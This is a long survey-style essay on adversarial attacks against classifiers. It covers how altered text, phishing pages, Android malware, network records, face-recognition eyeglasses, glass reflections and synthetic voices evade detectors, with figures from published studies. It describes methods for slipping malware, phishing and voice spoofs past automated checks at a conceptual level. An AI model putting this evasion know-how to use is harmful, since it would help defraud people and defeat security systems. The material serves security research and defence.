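Researchers who study altered text usually test whether its meaning survives. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, separate this from naturalness, which they define as whether readers think a person wrote the text. They asked 378 people to judge short film and service reviews, including some altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants correctly identified the sentiment of 88.8% of the originals but 71.9% of the altered versions. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, not much better than guessing. Some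 of these attacks had probably changed what the review said, so the classifier's new answer may have been correct.

Altered text can keep its meaning and still look suspicious to readers. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Readers understood one method's reviews well enough to answer correctly 87.5% of the time, but they still suspected 59.1% of them. Automatic checks were a poor substitute for readers. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, whereas readers reported errors in about 40%.

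An automatic filter usually has no original to compare an input with and may have no way to judge meaning, but it can use a model trained on ordinary inputs to assign each input x a probability p(x), and reject x if p(x) is too low. This also rejects rare but legitimate inputs, such as a message in a language few customers use, and it can accept inputs that almost never occur. Suppose each item has 100 yes-or-no features, and each feature is independently "yes" with a probability of 60%. An item with 100 yeses is about 11 million times as probable as any particular item with 60, so the filter would accept it, even though nearly all real items have about 60 yeses and practically none have 100.

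A highly probable input can still be harmful. A fraudulent email, for example, can consist entirely of common business phrases. What counts as ordinary also depends on the source. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCOOTER* that many images in a widely used photograph collection have low resolution and uneven lighting. These images may look unusual to a modern viewer, but an altered image with the same flaws fits in with the collection.

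### Changes with an innocent explanation

Someone who has no original to compare with can judge only whether what they notice has an ordinary explanation. A new background on a login page might be a redesign, and a hiss on a recording might be a bad connection. Vakhshiteh and colleagues therefore distinguish imperceptible alterations from those that are perceptible but look natural. Patterned eyeglass frames are easy to see, but they look natural because people do wear unusual glasses. The size of such a change matters much less than whether people are used to seeing things like it.

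An attacker can also use an image generator to change a photograph's content, such as a person's hair colour, instead of adding faint noise. The generator represents the photograph as a compact list of numbers, and a small change to the list can produce a large but coherent change in the picture. The attacker can also generate a new picture from scratch. A norm can't measure how much that picture was changed, because there is no original to compare it with.

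Images altered to fool a classifier don't always look real to people. Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that recolour photographs and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. They asked 346 people to rate how real a mix of altered and unaltered images looked, on a five-point scale. An attack would pass if the average ratings for the two kinds of image differed by no more than 0.2 points. All six failed. The attacks had to make larger changes because the classifier had already been trained to resist small ones. The result applies only to these six attacks, published between 2018 and 2025, and a better generator could produce more realistic images.

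### How people judged altered phishing pages

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested phishing pages on both a detector and people. Their own detector, trained on features of web pages' code, caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in one of four ways: adding a row of small images at the bottom, inserting typos, filling the password box with readable text, or adding a background image. They used only the altered pages that the detector missed, and added 28 pages by real phishers that had got past a commercial detector.

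The study split 470 participants from the United States into two groups of 235. Each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages, each for a different well-known brand, and rated them from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Seven of the pages were legitimate. In one group, the other eight were unaltered phishing pages. In the other group, they were four laboratory pages, one for each type of alteration, and four pages from the wild.

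| Type of phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered, overall | 62% |
| Typos | 85% |
| Added images, readable password or new background | 50–56% |
| Found in the wild | 63% |

The group that recognised 51% of unaltered phishing pages called only 14% of legitimate pages phishing. Participants therefore weren't simply guessing, and when in doubt they mostly assumed a page was legitimate.

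Participants caught the altered pages more often overall because of the typos and the pages from the wild. After accounting for differences between participants and for their familiarity with the brands, Yuan and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct answer were about 5.6 times as high for pages with typos as for unaltered phishing pages, and 1.6 times as high for pages from the wild. The wild pages covered only eight of the brands, which may explain part of their difference. The other three alterations made no statistically significant difference, but modest effects remain possible. For new backgrounds, the estimate is compatible with odds from 30% lower to 23% higher.

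Participants' explanations show how a visible change can seem innocent. Of the 93 analysed comments on pages with typos, 74% mentioned the typos, but only 3 of 89 comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, and 11 of 137 mentioned the readable password. One participant took a security company's badge among the added images as a sign that the page was legitimate. How well the change fitted in also seemed to matter. Participants recognised 45.6% of the pages where the new background blended with the rest, and 56.8% where it clashed.

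Participants who said they visited a brand's website at least sometimes had about 16% lower odds of judging its page correctly. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is due to overconfidence.

All participants knew the study was about phishing, and Yuan and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on how well users would do. People who are trying to check a delivery are likely to be less alert. However, the screenshots left out the web address and had nothing to click on, so participants lacked clues that a careful user would have.

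### When a change warns the victim

A phisher succeeds only if the page gets past the detector and the victim then believes it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(detector misses the page) × P(victim believes it)

Yuan and colleagues' detector missed 2% of unaltered phishing pages, and participants failed to recognise 49% of such pages. If these rates also held in practice, an unaltered page would succeed about 1% of the time. An altered page that always got past the detector would succeed 15% of the time if it had typos and up to 50% of the time if it had a new background. Adding typos can therefore still help an attacker, even though most people notice them. Someone who tested only the detector would rate both alterations as equally dangerous, although the new background can deceive more than three times as many people.

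The conflict is clearest when the attacker can adjust the strength of a change. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) added misleading speech to videos and asked a model questions about them. The attack's measured success rate was 18.3% with the added speech muted and 21.9% at a low volume, where the 16 human listeners didn't notice the voice in 77.3% of their ratings. At a medium volume the success rate was 32.3%, but listeners noticed the voice in 69.6% of ratings. At the highest volume it was 54.7%, and listeners noticed the voice every time. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly found that readers of text became more suspicious as an attack replaced more words.

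An attacker who faces no human listener or reader can simply choose the strongest version, unless an automatic filter rejects it as too unusual.

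## Changing a real object without breaking it

An attacker has to send something that works, even if no person will see it. Malware has to run, a phishing page has to load and collect the password, and traffic has to follow network protocols. These objects make up the problem space, and the numerical descriptions of them that the classifier uses make up the feature space. An attacker who knows the classifier can often calculate which numbers would mislead it. Finding a working object with those numbers is harder, and sometimes none exists.

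### From features back to objects

Software computes the features x of an object z by a fixed procedure called the feature mapping, x = φ(z). With a photograph, an attacker can work backwards from the desired features to an image that produces them. A deep network computes features that vary smoothly with the pixel values, so the gradient shows how to alter each pixel, and any grid of permitted pixel values is an image.

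A malware detector might instead record whether a program contains certain permissions, web addresses and function calls. Each of these features is either 0 or 1, so an attacker has no gradient to follow back to the code. Many different programs have the same features, and some combinations of features can't occur in a working program. For example, a program that calls a function from a code library it doesn't include will crash. Researchers call the difficulty of working back from features to a program the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally describes attacks that have to get round it.

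### The objective and the four constraints

Let hᵢ(x) be the classifier's score for class i, and let t be the class the attacker wants. The attack objective is

fₜ(x) = (highest hᵢ(x) among the other classes) − hₜ(x)

The classifier chooses class t when fₜ is below zero. For malware, that happens when the harmless class outscores the malicious one. An attacker who wants a safety margin κ aims for a value below −κ. In the feature space, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes fₜ(x + δ) as low as possible within the limits on the features. In the problem space, the attacker looks for a sequence of changes T to the object itself that makes fₜ(φ(T(z))) as low as possible. The altered object T(z) must also satisfy four constraints.

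Available transformations are the changes the attacker can carry out automatically. An attacker can usually add code to a finished program, but removing code is risky because the program may need it.

Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests on which the original and the altered version must give the same results. Two versions that pass may still differ in behavior the tests don't cover.

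An object is plausible if a person who inspects it takes it for an ordinary one. An analyst inspecting a program, for example, could notice a function call whose result the program never uses.

Robustness to preprocessing means the changes survive whatever the defender does to an object before classifying it, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. An earlier Android attack only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The malware still worked, but a defender could find and delete permissions the code never used.

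### Side effects

Suppose an attacker wants to add one function call that is typical of harmless apps. The call needs valid inputs, the inputs need code to produce them, and that code may need a library. Each addition can introduce features beyond the one the attacker wanted. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered object's features are x + δ + η, where x is the original features and δ is the intended change.

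The attacker usually can't calculate η exactly in advance, because the same code can have different side effects in two different apps. These side effects can raise or lower the malicious score. But if the attacker has already found the lowest possible score in the feature space, side effects can only raise the score, because no real object can score below that minimum.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A school uses a classifier to block games on its tablets. The classifier adds up the weights of five yes-or-no features and blocks any app that scores 2 or more. A racing game has animation (+2) and keeps score (+3), so it scores 5, and its author can't remove either feature without spoiling the game. The author can add a help page (−1), a map (−3) or access to the tablet's location (+2), but the map doesn't work without location access.

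| Added to the game | Score | Can the author build it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | yes |
| Help page | 4 | yes |
| Location access | 7 | yes |
| Location access and help page | 6 | yes |
| Map | 2 | no |
| Map and help page | 1 | no |
| Map and location access | 4 | yes |
| Map, location access and help page | 3 | yes |

Five yes-or-no features give 32 possible vectors. The lowest score is −4, for an app with a map and a help page but no animation or scorekeeping, which is no longer a racing game. Requiring animation and scorekeeping leaves the eight vectors in the table, and the link between map and location access rules out two of those, including the one with the lowest score, 1. The best version the author can build scores 3, and the school blocks it.

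No search method would help this author. *Phantomware* (2026) argues formally that the same can happen with malware, where the set of variants that keep their function and evade a given detector can be empty. But if the school blocked only apps that scored 3.5 or more, the version with all three additions would get through. The side effect would then have reduced the author's margin without preventing the evasion.

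### When an attack exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two conditions for problem-space attacks. The first, a necessary condition, is that some permitted change to the features would mislead the classifier. It is necessary because any real object that evades the classifier has a feature vector that also evades it. A defender who could show that no permitted feature vector evades the classifier would therefore have shown that no real object within those limits does either.

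The second condition is that, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker knows a valid change to the object that produces exactly that change. Together with the first condition, this is sufficient. It holds for images when the attacker can set each pixel independently. But an attacker can succeed without meeting the second condition. With the threshold at 3.5, the racing game gets through even though its author can't add the map by itself.

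Most software lies between the two conditions, so the attacker has to search. The attacker can alter the object at random and learn from the score which alterations help, or use the gradient to choose desirable features and then look for real components that contain them. An attacker who can control some features exactly can limit the search to those.

### An experiment with Android apps

To test their account, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that examines an app without running it and uses yes-or-no features such as permissions, web addresses and components. They also attacked a hardened version, which spreads its weights more evenly so an attacker must change more features. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of both classifiers.

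The researchers copied pieces of working code from harmless apps into malware. Each piece contained a feature that the classifier associated with harmless apps, along with the code that feature depended on. They discarded pieces whose side effects outweighed the wanted feature and made an app look more malicious. The copied code never ran, so the malware should behave as before.

Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 and the hardened version detected 4,108. The researchers altered only apps that the classifier had detected. In one setting the altered app just had to cross the threshold, and in the other its score had to be well inside the range of harmless apps.

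| Classifier | Score required | Altered without a software error | Share of those that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | just past the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | well inside the harmless range | 85.0% | 100% |
| Hardened version | just past the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Hardened version | well inside the harmless range | 73.3% | 100% |

The errors came from bugs in a research tool, and Pierazzi and colleagues don't see them as an obstacle in principle. But anyone using the same tool would have run into them, so the third column is the better estimate of how often the whole procedure worked. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

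Early trials added so many permissions that the apps might have looked suspicious, so the researchers set a limit. After that, most altered apps had general statistics within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless ones. Evading the hardened version of DREBIN required changing more features, but the resulting apps differed little in these statistics from those that evaded the original. A single piece of copied code can switch on many features, so the number of features changed is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

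The evidence that the altered malware still worked is weaker. The researchers installed and started the apps on a simulated phone, but they couldn't test every function and relied mainly on the added code never running. They didn't ask analysts whether the code looked ordinary. The method also depends on the detector reading the code without watching what the app does when it runs.

Even so, the experiment improved on earlier work. A previous attack, which added and modified code using material from the same app, broke most of the apps it altered. These apps failed after about ten or more changes on average, but evading the hardened classifier takes more than 50.

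### Web pages, records and network traffic

Web pages are the easiest to change without breaking, because very different code can produce the same visible page. Detectors often use features such as the share of a page's links that lead to other websites. If four of a page's ten links lead elsewhere, the share is 40%. An attacker can lower it to 10% by adding thirty links to the page's own site, without changing what a visitor sees or where the page sends the password.

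In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) designed 14 kinds of change to a phishing page's code that preserve its function and appearance. By using the detector's score to choose among them, they completely evaded a set of research detectors within 30 queries per page. They also cite an earlier study in which simpler changes, made without using the score, caused some detectors to rate phishing pages as more malicious. Preserving the page is fairly easy, but a change must also alter the features the detector uses in a way that lowers its score.

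The result also holds for deployed systems. Lei and colleagues attacked a phishing filter that major browsers were using at the time and succeeded with every page, taking less than a second per page on average. They compared images from before and after the changes to check that the pages looked the same.

For tabular records, such as loan applications, the features are often the form entries themselves, so the attacker has little trouble translating features back into a record. But the entries have to obey rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, distinguishes three types of rule. Some entries, such as a date of birth, can't change. Others have a fixed format, so an age must be a whole number within a sensible range. And some depend on each other, as when total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus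 credit card debt.

A record can obey all these rules and still fail as an attack. Changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one entry, but a bank would be right to assess the application differently.

The constraints are tighter for network traffic. An intrusion detector typically receives a summary of each connection, called a flow record, with entries such as packet and byte counts. A connection that sent 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500 bytes per packet, so an attack that lowers only the average to 450 produces a record that no connection could generate. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) contrasts these linked entries with the features of phishing pages, most of which an attacker can realistically alter. Some network features, such as the time a message takes to reach another computer and return, are also largely outside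 the attacker's control.

### How much the constraints protect

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* that such rules gave network detectors little protection against evasion. They worked with two collections of flow records and learned from the data which values could occur with which protocol, the set of rules a connection follows. In one collection, an attacker could change 112 numerical features of TCP flows, compared with 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

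Their attack obeyed these limits and still succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a typical run on the first collection, it changed about four of 123 numerical features. It often changed the service to internet chat, which the constraints allowed. Chat connections in the training data were overwhelmingly harmless, so the classifier had learned to treat chat as a sign of harmless traffic.

The researchers then made randomly chosen features unchangeable. The attack's success rate began to fall noticeably when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the original 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. These were hard cases, because the researchers had chosen the attack records that the classifier recognised most confidently.

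But Sheatsley and colleagues worked only in the feature space and never generated any network traffic. Their method could switch a record from UDP to TCP to change a feature that required TCP. The new record describes a possible connection, but that connection may no longer carry out the original attack. Locking random features tests this only indirectly, because a real attack depends on particular features, which may be the ones the attacker needs to change. The classifiers were also only about 75% to 77% accurate on unaltered records, and one of the collections is based on data from 1999.

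A year later, much of the same team reached a more favourable view of constraints in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), using a stricter way to learn them. Their method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that a real record breaks. If the data contain secure remote logins only over TCP and clock synchronisation only over UDP, the method keeps the rules that tie these services to their protocols. For a network dataset reduced to 11 features, 5,330 rules remained.

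Up to 82% of the examples from a standard attack broke at least one rule. When the researchers repaired the examples to fit the rules, the classifier's accuracy recovered by up to 34%. They counted examples they couldn't repair as failures for the attacker, which is reasonable because a defender can check the same rules and discard any record that breaks them. The check has a small drawback, since rules learned from the training data also rejected 1.7% of new, unaltered network records.

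The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The standard attack changes many features slightly, which breaks many rules. The 2021 team also built an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and repair succeeded almost every time. Constraints therefore seem to stop attacks that ignore them much more reliably than attacks designed around them. But a repaired example may still fail to mislead the classifier, so producing valid examples doesn't prove that the one-feature attack works.

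More recent methods include the rules in the search from the start. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds a penalty for each violation and adjusts the penalties during the search. Suppose a loan application lists a mortgage of 90,000 and card debt of 5,000. Lowering the stated total to 93,000 would break the addition rule by 2,000, and the penalty would push the search back towards a consistent record. The method also learns rules from data when nobody has written them down.

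*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses two attacks of this kind on models trained in advance to work on many different tables. One repairs the record after every step. In the loan example, a repair could undo the attacker's change by setting the total back to 95,000, or alter another feature by lowering one of the debts. The other searches for records that at the same time mislead the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules.

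These methods work when someone can write the rules as formulas or learn them from records. Nobody has a complete set of formulas for what makes a program run, which is why Pierazzi and colleagues had to build and test their apps. Many studies still skip the rules. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* lets all five of its attacks change features freely, and warns that changing only a few features doesn't make an attack more realistic. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also altered flow records without checking whether a network could produce them, and they present the results only as evidence of a weakness in the model. They cite another method that alters the packets themselves, which comes closer to showing what an attacker could send.

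## How face and voice matching is misled

An attacker standing in front of a camera has less control over what the software receives than one who sends a file and can choose every byte of it. They can change only their appearance, and the lighting, angle and camera also affect the image. To pass as another person, they must also match a particular face.

### How the software decides that two faces match

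Face verification begins with enrolment. The user supplies a reference picture t, and software finds the face, aligns it and corrects the brightness. A neural network f then turns the picture into an embedding f(t), typically a list of several hundred numbers, which the system stores. When someone later claims to be that user, the system takes a new picture x, computes f(x) in the same way and compares the two lists. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, give a common measure, the cosine similarity:

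cos(f(x), f(t)) = f(x)·f(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(t)‖)

If each list is treated as an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the person if cos(f(x), f(t)) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Many voice systems work the same way, with embeddings computed from recordings.

Verification compares a person's face or voice with one stored embedding. Identification compares it with the embeddings of everyone enrolled and picks the closest match, which many systems accept only if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

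### Avoiding recognition and passing as someone else

An attacker may want the system not to recognise them (an avoidance attack) or to accept them as a chosen person (an impersonation attack). Suppose the similarity threshold τ is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53°. Ana's new picture has a similarity of 0.8 (37°) to her own stored embedding and 0 (90°) to Ben's. To avoid recognition, she has to turn the new picture's embedding at least 16° further from her stored one. To pass as Ben, she has to turn it 37° directly towards his.

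The direction of a change to an embedding matters even more than its size. If the embeddings have 512 numbers and Ana turns hers by 45° in a random direction, its similarity to her stored embedding falls to about 0.57, so the system no longer recognises her. Its similarity to Ben's typically stays within about 0.03 of zero. A random change might therefore let her avoid recognition, but it has practically no chance of making her match Ben. Vakhshiteh and colleagues likewise explain that avoidance is easier because more outcomes count as success. For people who look alike, impersonation can be easier than avoidance. If Ana already had a similarity of 0.5 to Ben, she would need to turn her embedding only 7° to pass as him.

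### What the physical world does to a small change

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first attacked a face recognition model by editing digital pictures. They knew the model's internals and could change any pixel on the face. Every attempt to avoid recognition or impersonate someone else succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning such changes introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the change.

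Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Turning the head stretches or hides part of a pattern, and lighting can change its colours. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) also lists distance among the conditions that weaken a perturbation. Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones also alter recordings, and compression discards detail that listeners hardly miss. A phone line that samples sound 8,000 times a second can't carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz, so any part of a perturbation above that limit is lost.

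The standard remedy is to search for a pattern that works under many simulated conditions instead of in a single picture. For impersonation, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises the average loss

(1/N) Σₖ [1 − cos(f(Tₖ(x, p)), f(t))], summed over k = 1 to N

Here x is a picture of the attacker and t is the target's reference picture. The function Tₖ places the pattern on the attacker's face and simulates the k-th combination of lighting, angle and camera. Researchers call averaging over these combinations "expectation over transformation". To avoid recognition, the attacker instead minimises the average similarity to their own stored embedding.

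Suppose one pattern gives a similarity of 0.9 in one condition and 0.1 in four others, while a second gives 0.65 in all five. The averages are 0.26 and 0.65, so the search selects the second pattern, which passes a threshold of 0.6 every time. But a good average doesn't guarantee success in each condition. A pattern that scores 0.9 three times and 0.2 twice averages 0.62 but fails in two of the five conditions. The method also can't account for conditions that the simulation leaves out.

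### The eyeglass experiments

Sharif and colleagues used an early version of this approach to design coloured eyeglass frames. They optimised each pattern over many pictures of the wearer and moved the frames slightly during the search. They penalised abrupt colour changes and colours their printer couldn't reproduce. They then printed the patterns and stuck them to real glasses.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test two laboratory models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The models were about 97% accurate on ordinary pictures, and the researchers had full knowledge of both. They took 30 to 50 pictures per session at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows, while each wearer kept a neutral expression and moved slightly. The table gives the share of pictures in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, success also required the model to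 assign the target a probability above 0.85 for the smaller model or 0.90 for the larger.

| Model | Wearer | Avoidance | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
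| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Avoidance worked for every wearer, but impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces. Each wearer had a different, randomly chosen target on each model, and two of the six targets proved difficult. Without a threshold, an impersonation succeeded if the target ranked above the other people on the model's list, which is easier than passing a verification system. The last column applies a threshold, so it is closer to an access check. Three of the six impersonations in that column succeeded in at least three quarters of the pictures.

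Wearer C at first failed completely to avoid recognition by the smaller model. He was the only person in its training pictures who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that the model associated glasses with him. He succeeded only after they enlarged the frames from about 6% to 10% of the picture, which made them more conspicuous. They didn't test whether bystanders would find any of the glasses odd.

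They also tried to impersonate people on a commercial recognition service, which they had trained on the same ten people. The attack succeeded for all four attacker–target pairs, taking an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. However, they only edited the glasses into digital pictures and never wore them in front of a camera.

Another way to avoid recognition is to stop the software from finding a face at all. In another digital-only test, Sharif and colleagues altered 20 portraits to mislead a face detector in wide use at the time. Changing only the face worked on 19 of them, with an average change of 16.06 per pixel. When they added accessories such as a wig, a winter hat or bright contact lenses beforehand, the method worked on all 20 and the average change fell to 3.01.

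### From glasses to make-up and reflected faces

Researchers have since tried stickers, hats, infrared light and projected patterns. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most studies of adversarial make-up have aimed at impersonation, and that such attacks have been hard to reproduce in the real world. It reports better results for attackers with textured 3D-printed masks, which can mislead both a recognition model and software that looks for fakes.

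Few of these studies tested complete products. Wang and colleagues cite 26 that evaluated physical attacks in laboratory settings and four that used complete systems, such as face unlocking on phones, in uncontrolled conditions. Laboratory studies that send pictures to a commercial service still don't test the product's camera or any checks built into it.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch designed without access to the target model's internals. In most of the video frames the paper presents, the wearer's face scored as more similar to unrelated people than to the wearer. An identification system that picks the closest match would name the wrong person. This demonstrates avoidance, but not that the wearer could pass as a chosen person. A verification system might still recognise the wearer if the similarity to their own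 stored embedding stayed above the threshold.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, use a nineteenth-century stage illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden picture. A camera looking through the glass at one face also sees a faint reflection of another. With glass that reflects about 9% of the light, the camera receives

captured image = 0.91 × (face behind the glass) + 0.09 × (reflected face)

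The reflected picture must be about ten times as bright as the real face to contribute equally to the blend, so strong daylight should make the attack harder. Unlike the glasses, the reflection doesn't need a calculated pattern. If the embedding of an equal blend lay halfway between two embeddings at right angles, it would have a similarity of 0.71 to each, enough to match both people at a threshold of 0.6. Real networks aren't that simple, but this helps explain why a blend can match someone who looks nothing like the attacker.

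Fitzsimmons and Czajka report high impersonation rates on five open-source face models, using 100 identities. They set the models to accept 1% or 5% of ordinary impostors, which is lenient for controlling access. Instead of living attackers, they used photographs on a laptop screen behind the glass. They argue that living people would give the same result, partly because their fake-detection models rejected fewer than 6.67% of the genuine samples. But those samples were also photographs on a screen, which a good fake-detection model ought to reject. The experiment is therefore better evidence about matching blended faces than about getting past a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera.

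### One input that matches many people

A blend can match two people, and some inputs may match many more. Researchers call such an input a master face or, for fingerprints, a master print. An attacker could use one without knowing what the victim looks like.

If everyone's embeddings are at right angles to each other, simple blending soon stops working as more people are added. An equal blend of k such embeddings has a similarity of 1/√k to each of them, which is 0.71 for two people but only 0.58 for three. At a threshold of 0.6, a blend of two people matches both, but adding a third makes it match none of them.

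Real embeddings can form clusters, however, such as among people of similar age and appearance. Suppose every two people in a large group have a similarity of 0.49. Nobody in the group can pass as anyone else in it, because 0.49 is below the threshold of 0.6. But an embedding at the centre of the group has a similarity of about √0.49 = 0.7 to every member, so a face that produced it would match them all. A test that compares only real people with one another would miss this weakness. A master face can match more people when the model groups them more tightly or the threshold is lower, but there may be no realistic face that produces the central embedding.

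Fingerprint readers on phones can make an attacker's task easier. A small sensor captures only part of a fingertip, so a phone may store several partial prints and accept a match with any of them. If a stranger's print had an independent 0.1% chance of matching each of 12 stored partial prints, it would unlock the phone about 1.2% of the time. With the same chance of matching each employee, an ordinary stranger could open a door that admits any of 1,000 employees about 63% of the time.

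Master faces differ from what Wang and colleagues call universal attacks, which use a single perturbation that works on many input pictures, such as one pattern that several attackers could wear. Wang and colleagues report that such patterns are hard to optimise and succeed less often than patterns made for one picture.

### Replayed, perturbed and synthetic voices

The simplest attack on voice verification is replay, in which the attacker plays a recording of the victim. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) traces the first documented case to the 1990s. Prompting the speaker to repeat a random phrase can make replay much harder, since the attacker probably has no recording of the victim saying it.

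A perturbation attack usually starts with speech from someone other than the victim, often the attacker. The attacker adds a sound calculated to move the recording's embedding towards the victim's, though a listener may still hear the original speaker. Kamel and colleagues find that such attacks work when the attacker has full access to the model, but often fail once a loudspeaker plays the recording.

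Synthetic speech imitates the victim's voice. It can be generated from text or converted from another person's speech, and it can contain any phrase the system requires. The attacker doesn't need to know how the verification model works, because any model that recognises the victim's voice is likely to give a good imitation a high score. The imitation also sounds like the victim to a person who later reviews the call.

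Operators therefore add an anti-spoofing countermeasure, a second classifier that labels speech as coming from a person or a machine. Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, studied systems that accept a recording only if the voice matches, the words are the requested ones and the countermeasure labels the speech as human.

Kassis and Hengartner suspected that countermeasures relied on superficial signs of synthetic speech. For example, speech generators often leave the gaps between words completely silent, while real recordings contain faint sounds from the speaker and the microphone. Without querying the target, they altered the gaps, the balance of frequencies and other such signs. The changes had to be small enough to preserve the voice and the words. If a countermeasure has learned to treat complete silence as a sign of synthetic speech, adding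 faint sound to the gaps removes that sign.

The researchers tested 474 synthetic recordings imitating 48 people, which they had selected by ear for their quality. The most vulnerable countermeasure accepted 1.90% of the unaltered recordings and 65.82% of the altered ones. The newest countermeasure, designed to handle phone audio, accepted 1.89% of the unaltered recordings and 11.6% of the altered ones.

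### Success after several attempts

The next table gives the estimated chance of passing all three checks within three or six attempts. All the countermeasures were open-source research models, and the commercial verifier was an Amazon call-centre product.

| Combination | Unaltered, 3 / 6 attempts | Altered, 3 / 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most vulnerable countermeasure, laboratory verifier | 5.56% / 10.82% | 91.83% / 99.33% |
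| Newest countermeasure, same laboratory verifier | 5.56% / 10.82% | 24.35% / 42.78% |
| Newest countermeasure, commercial verifier | 4.43% / 8.67% | 8.62% / 16.49% |
| Lowest result for altered speech, commercial verifier | 1.91% / 3.78% | 4.90% / 9.55% |

Kassis and Hengartner estimated the probability p of success in one attempt and calculated the chance of at least one success in n attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, rather than measuring it through repeated attempts. In the second row, p is about 8.9% for altered speech, which gives 24% after three attempts and 43% after six. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the system always recognised synthetic speech imitating some victims and never recognised it for others, further attempts on the same victim would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 8.9%. The true figure for six attempts is probably between 8.9% and 43%, and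 it matters only if the system allows six attempts.

The estimate for the word check is also rough. It comes from 25 altered recordings. One commercial transcription service gave the same words for these as for the originals 76% of the time, and another did so 96% of the time. Kassis and Hengartner used the average, 86%, in every calculation.

No deployed product combined the checks in the last two rows. Amazon's verifier had no countermeasure at the time and accepted 69.15% of the unaltered synthetic recordings, so plain synthetic speech was enough to mislead it. Altering the recordings slightly lowered the acceptance rate, to 65.3%. Kassis and Hengartner did not test the countermeasure that Amazon added after they reported their results.

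They also sent the recordings through the telephone network. Only eight of the 14 countermeasures were suitable for phone audio. In single attempts over the phone, the newest of these accepted 6.03% of altered recordings, compared with 1.52% of unaltered ones. The other seven accepted between 22% and 57% of the altered recordings. The newest countermeasure had accepted 11.6% without phone transmission, so the phone network weakened the attack on it but didn't stop it.

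In a small listening test, 20 people judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They said "different" for 18% of the pairs in which both recordings came from one person, 30% of the pairs with a genuine recording and an unaltered imitation, and 50% of the pairs with a genuine recording and an altered imitation. Kassis and Hengartner describe the 50% as no better than guessing, but the lower rates for the other pairs show that the alterations made the voice less convincing. A reviewer would still have missed many of the altered imitations.

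### Voice attacks since 2023

Kamel and colleagues reviewed 86 studies from a search that ran to March 2026. They conclude that synthetic speech is a more mature threat than perturbation, and that attackers who adapt to a countermeasure can still get past it. The studies used different recordings and models, and the reviewers didn't repeat the tests under common conditions, so the survey can't establish how much safer newer systems are than those of 2023.

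The survey also describes large frauds, including one in 2024 in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Kamel and colleagues treat these cases as evidence that voice authentication is already under attack. But the Arup fakes deceived a person, and the account doesn't mention a voice verifier, so the case is better evidence that synthetic voices convince people than that they get past automatic checks.

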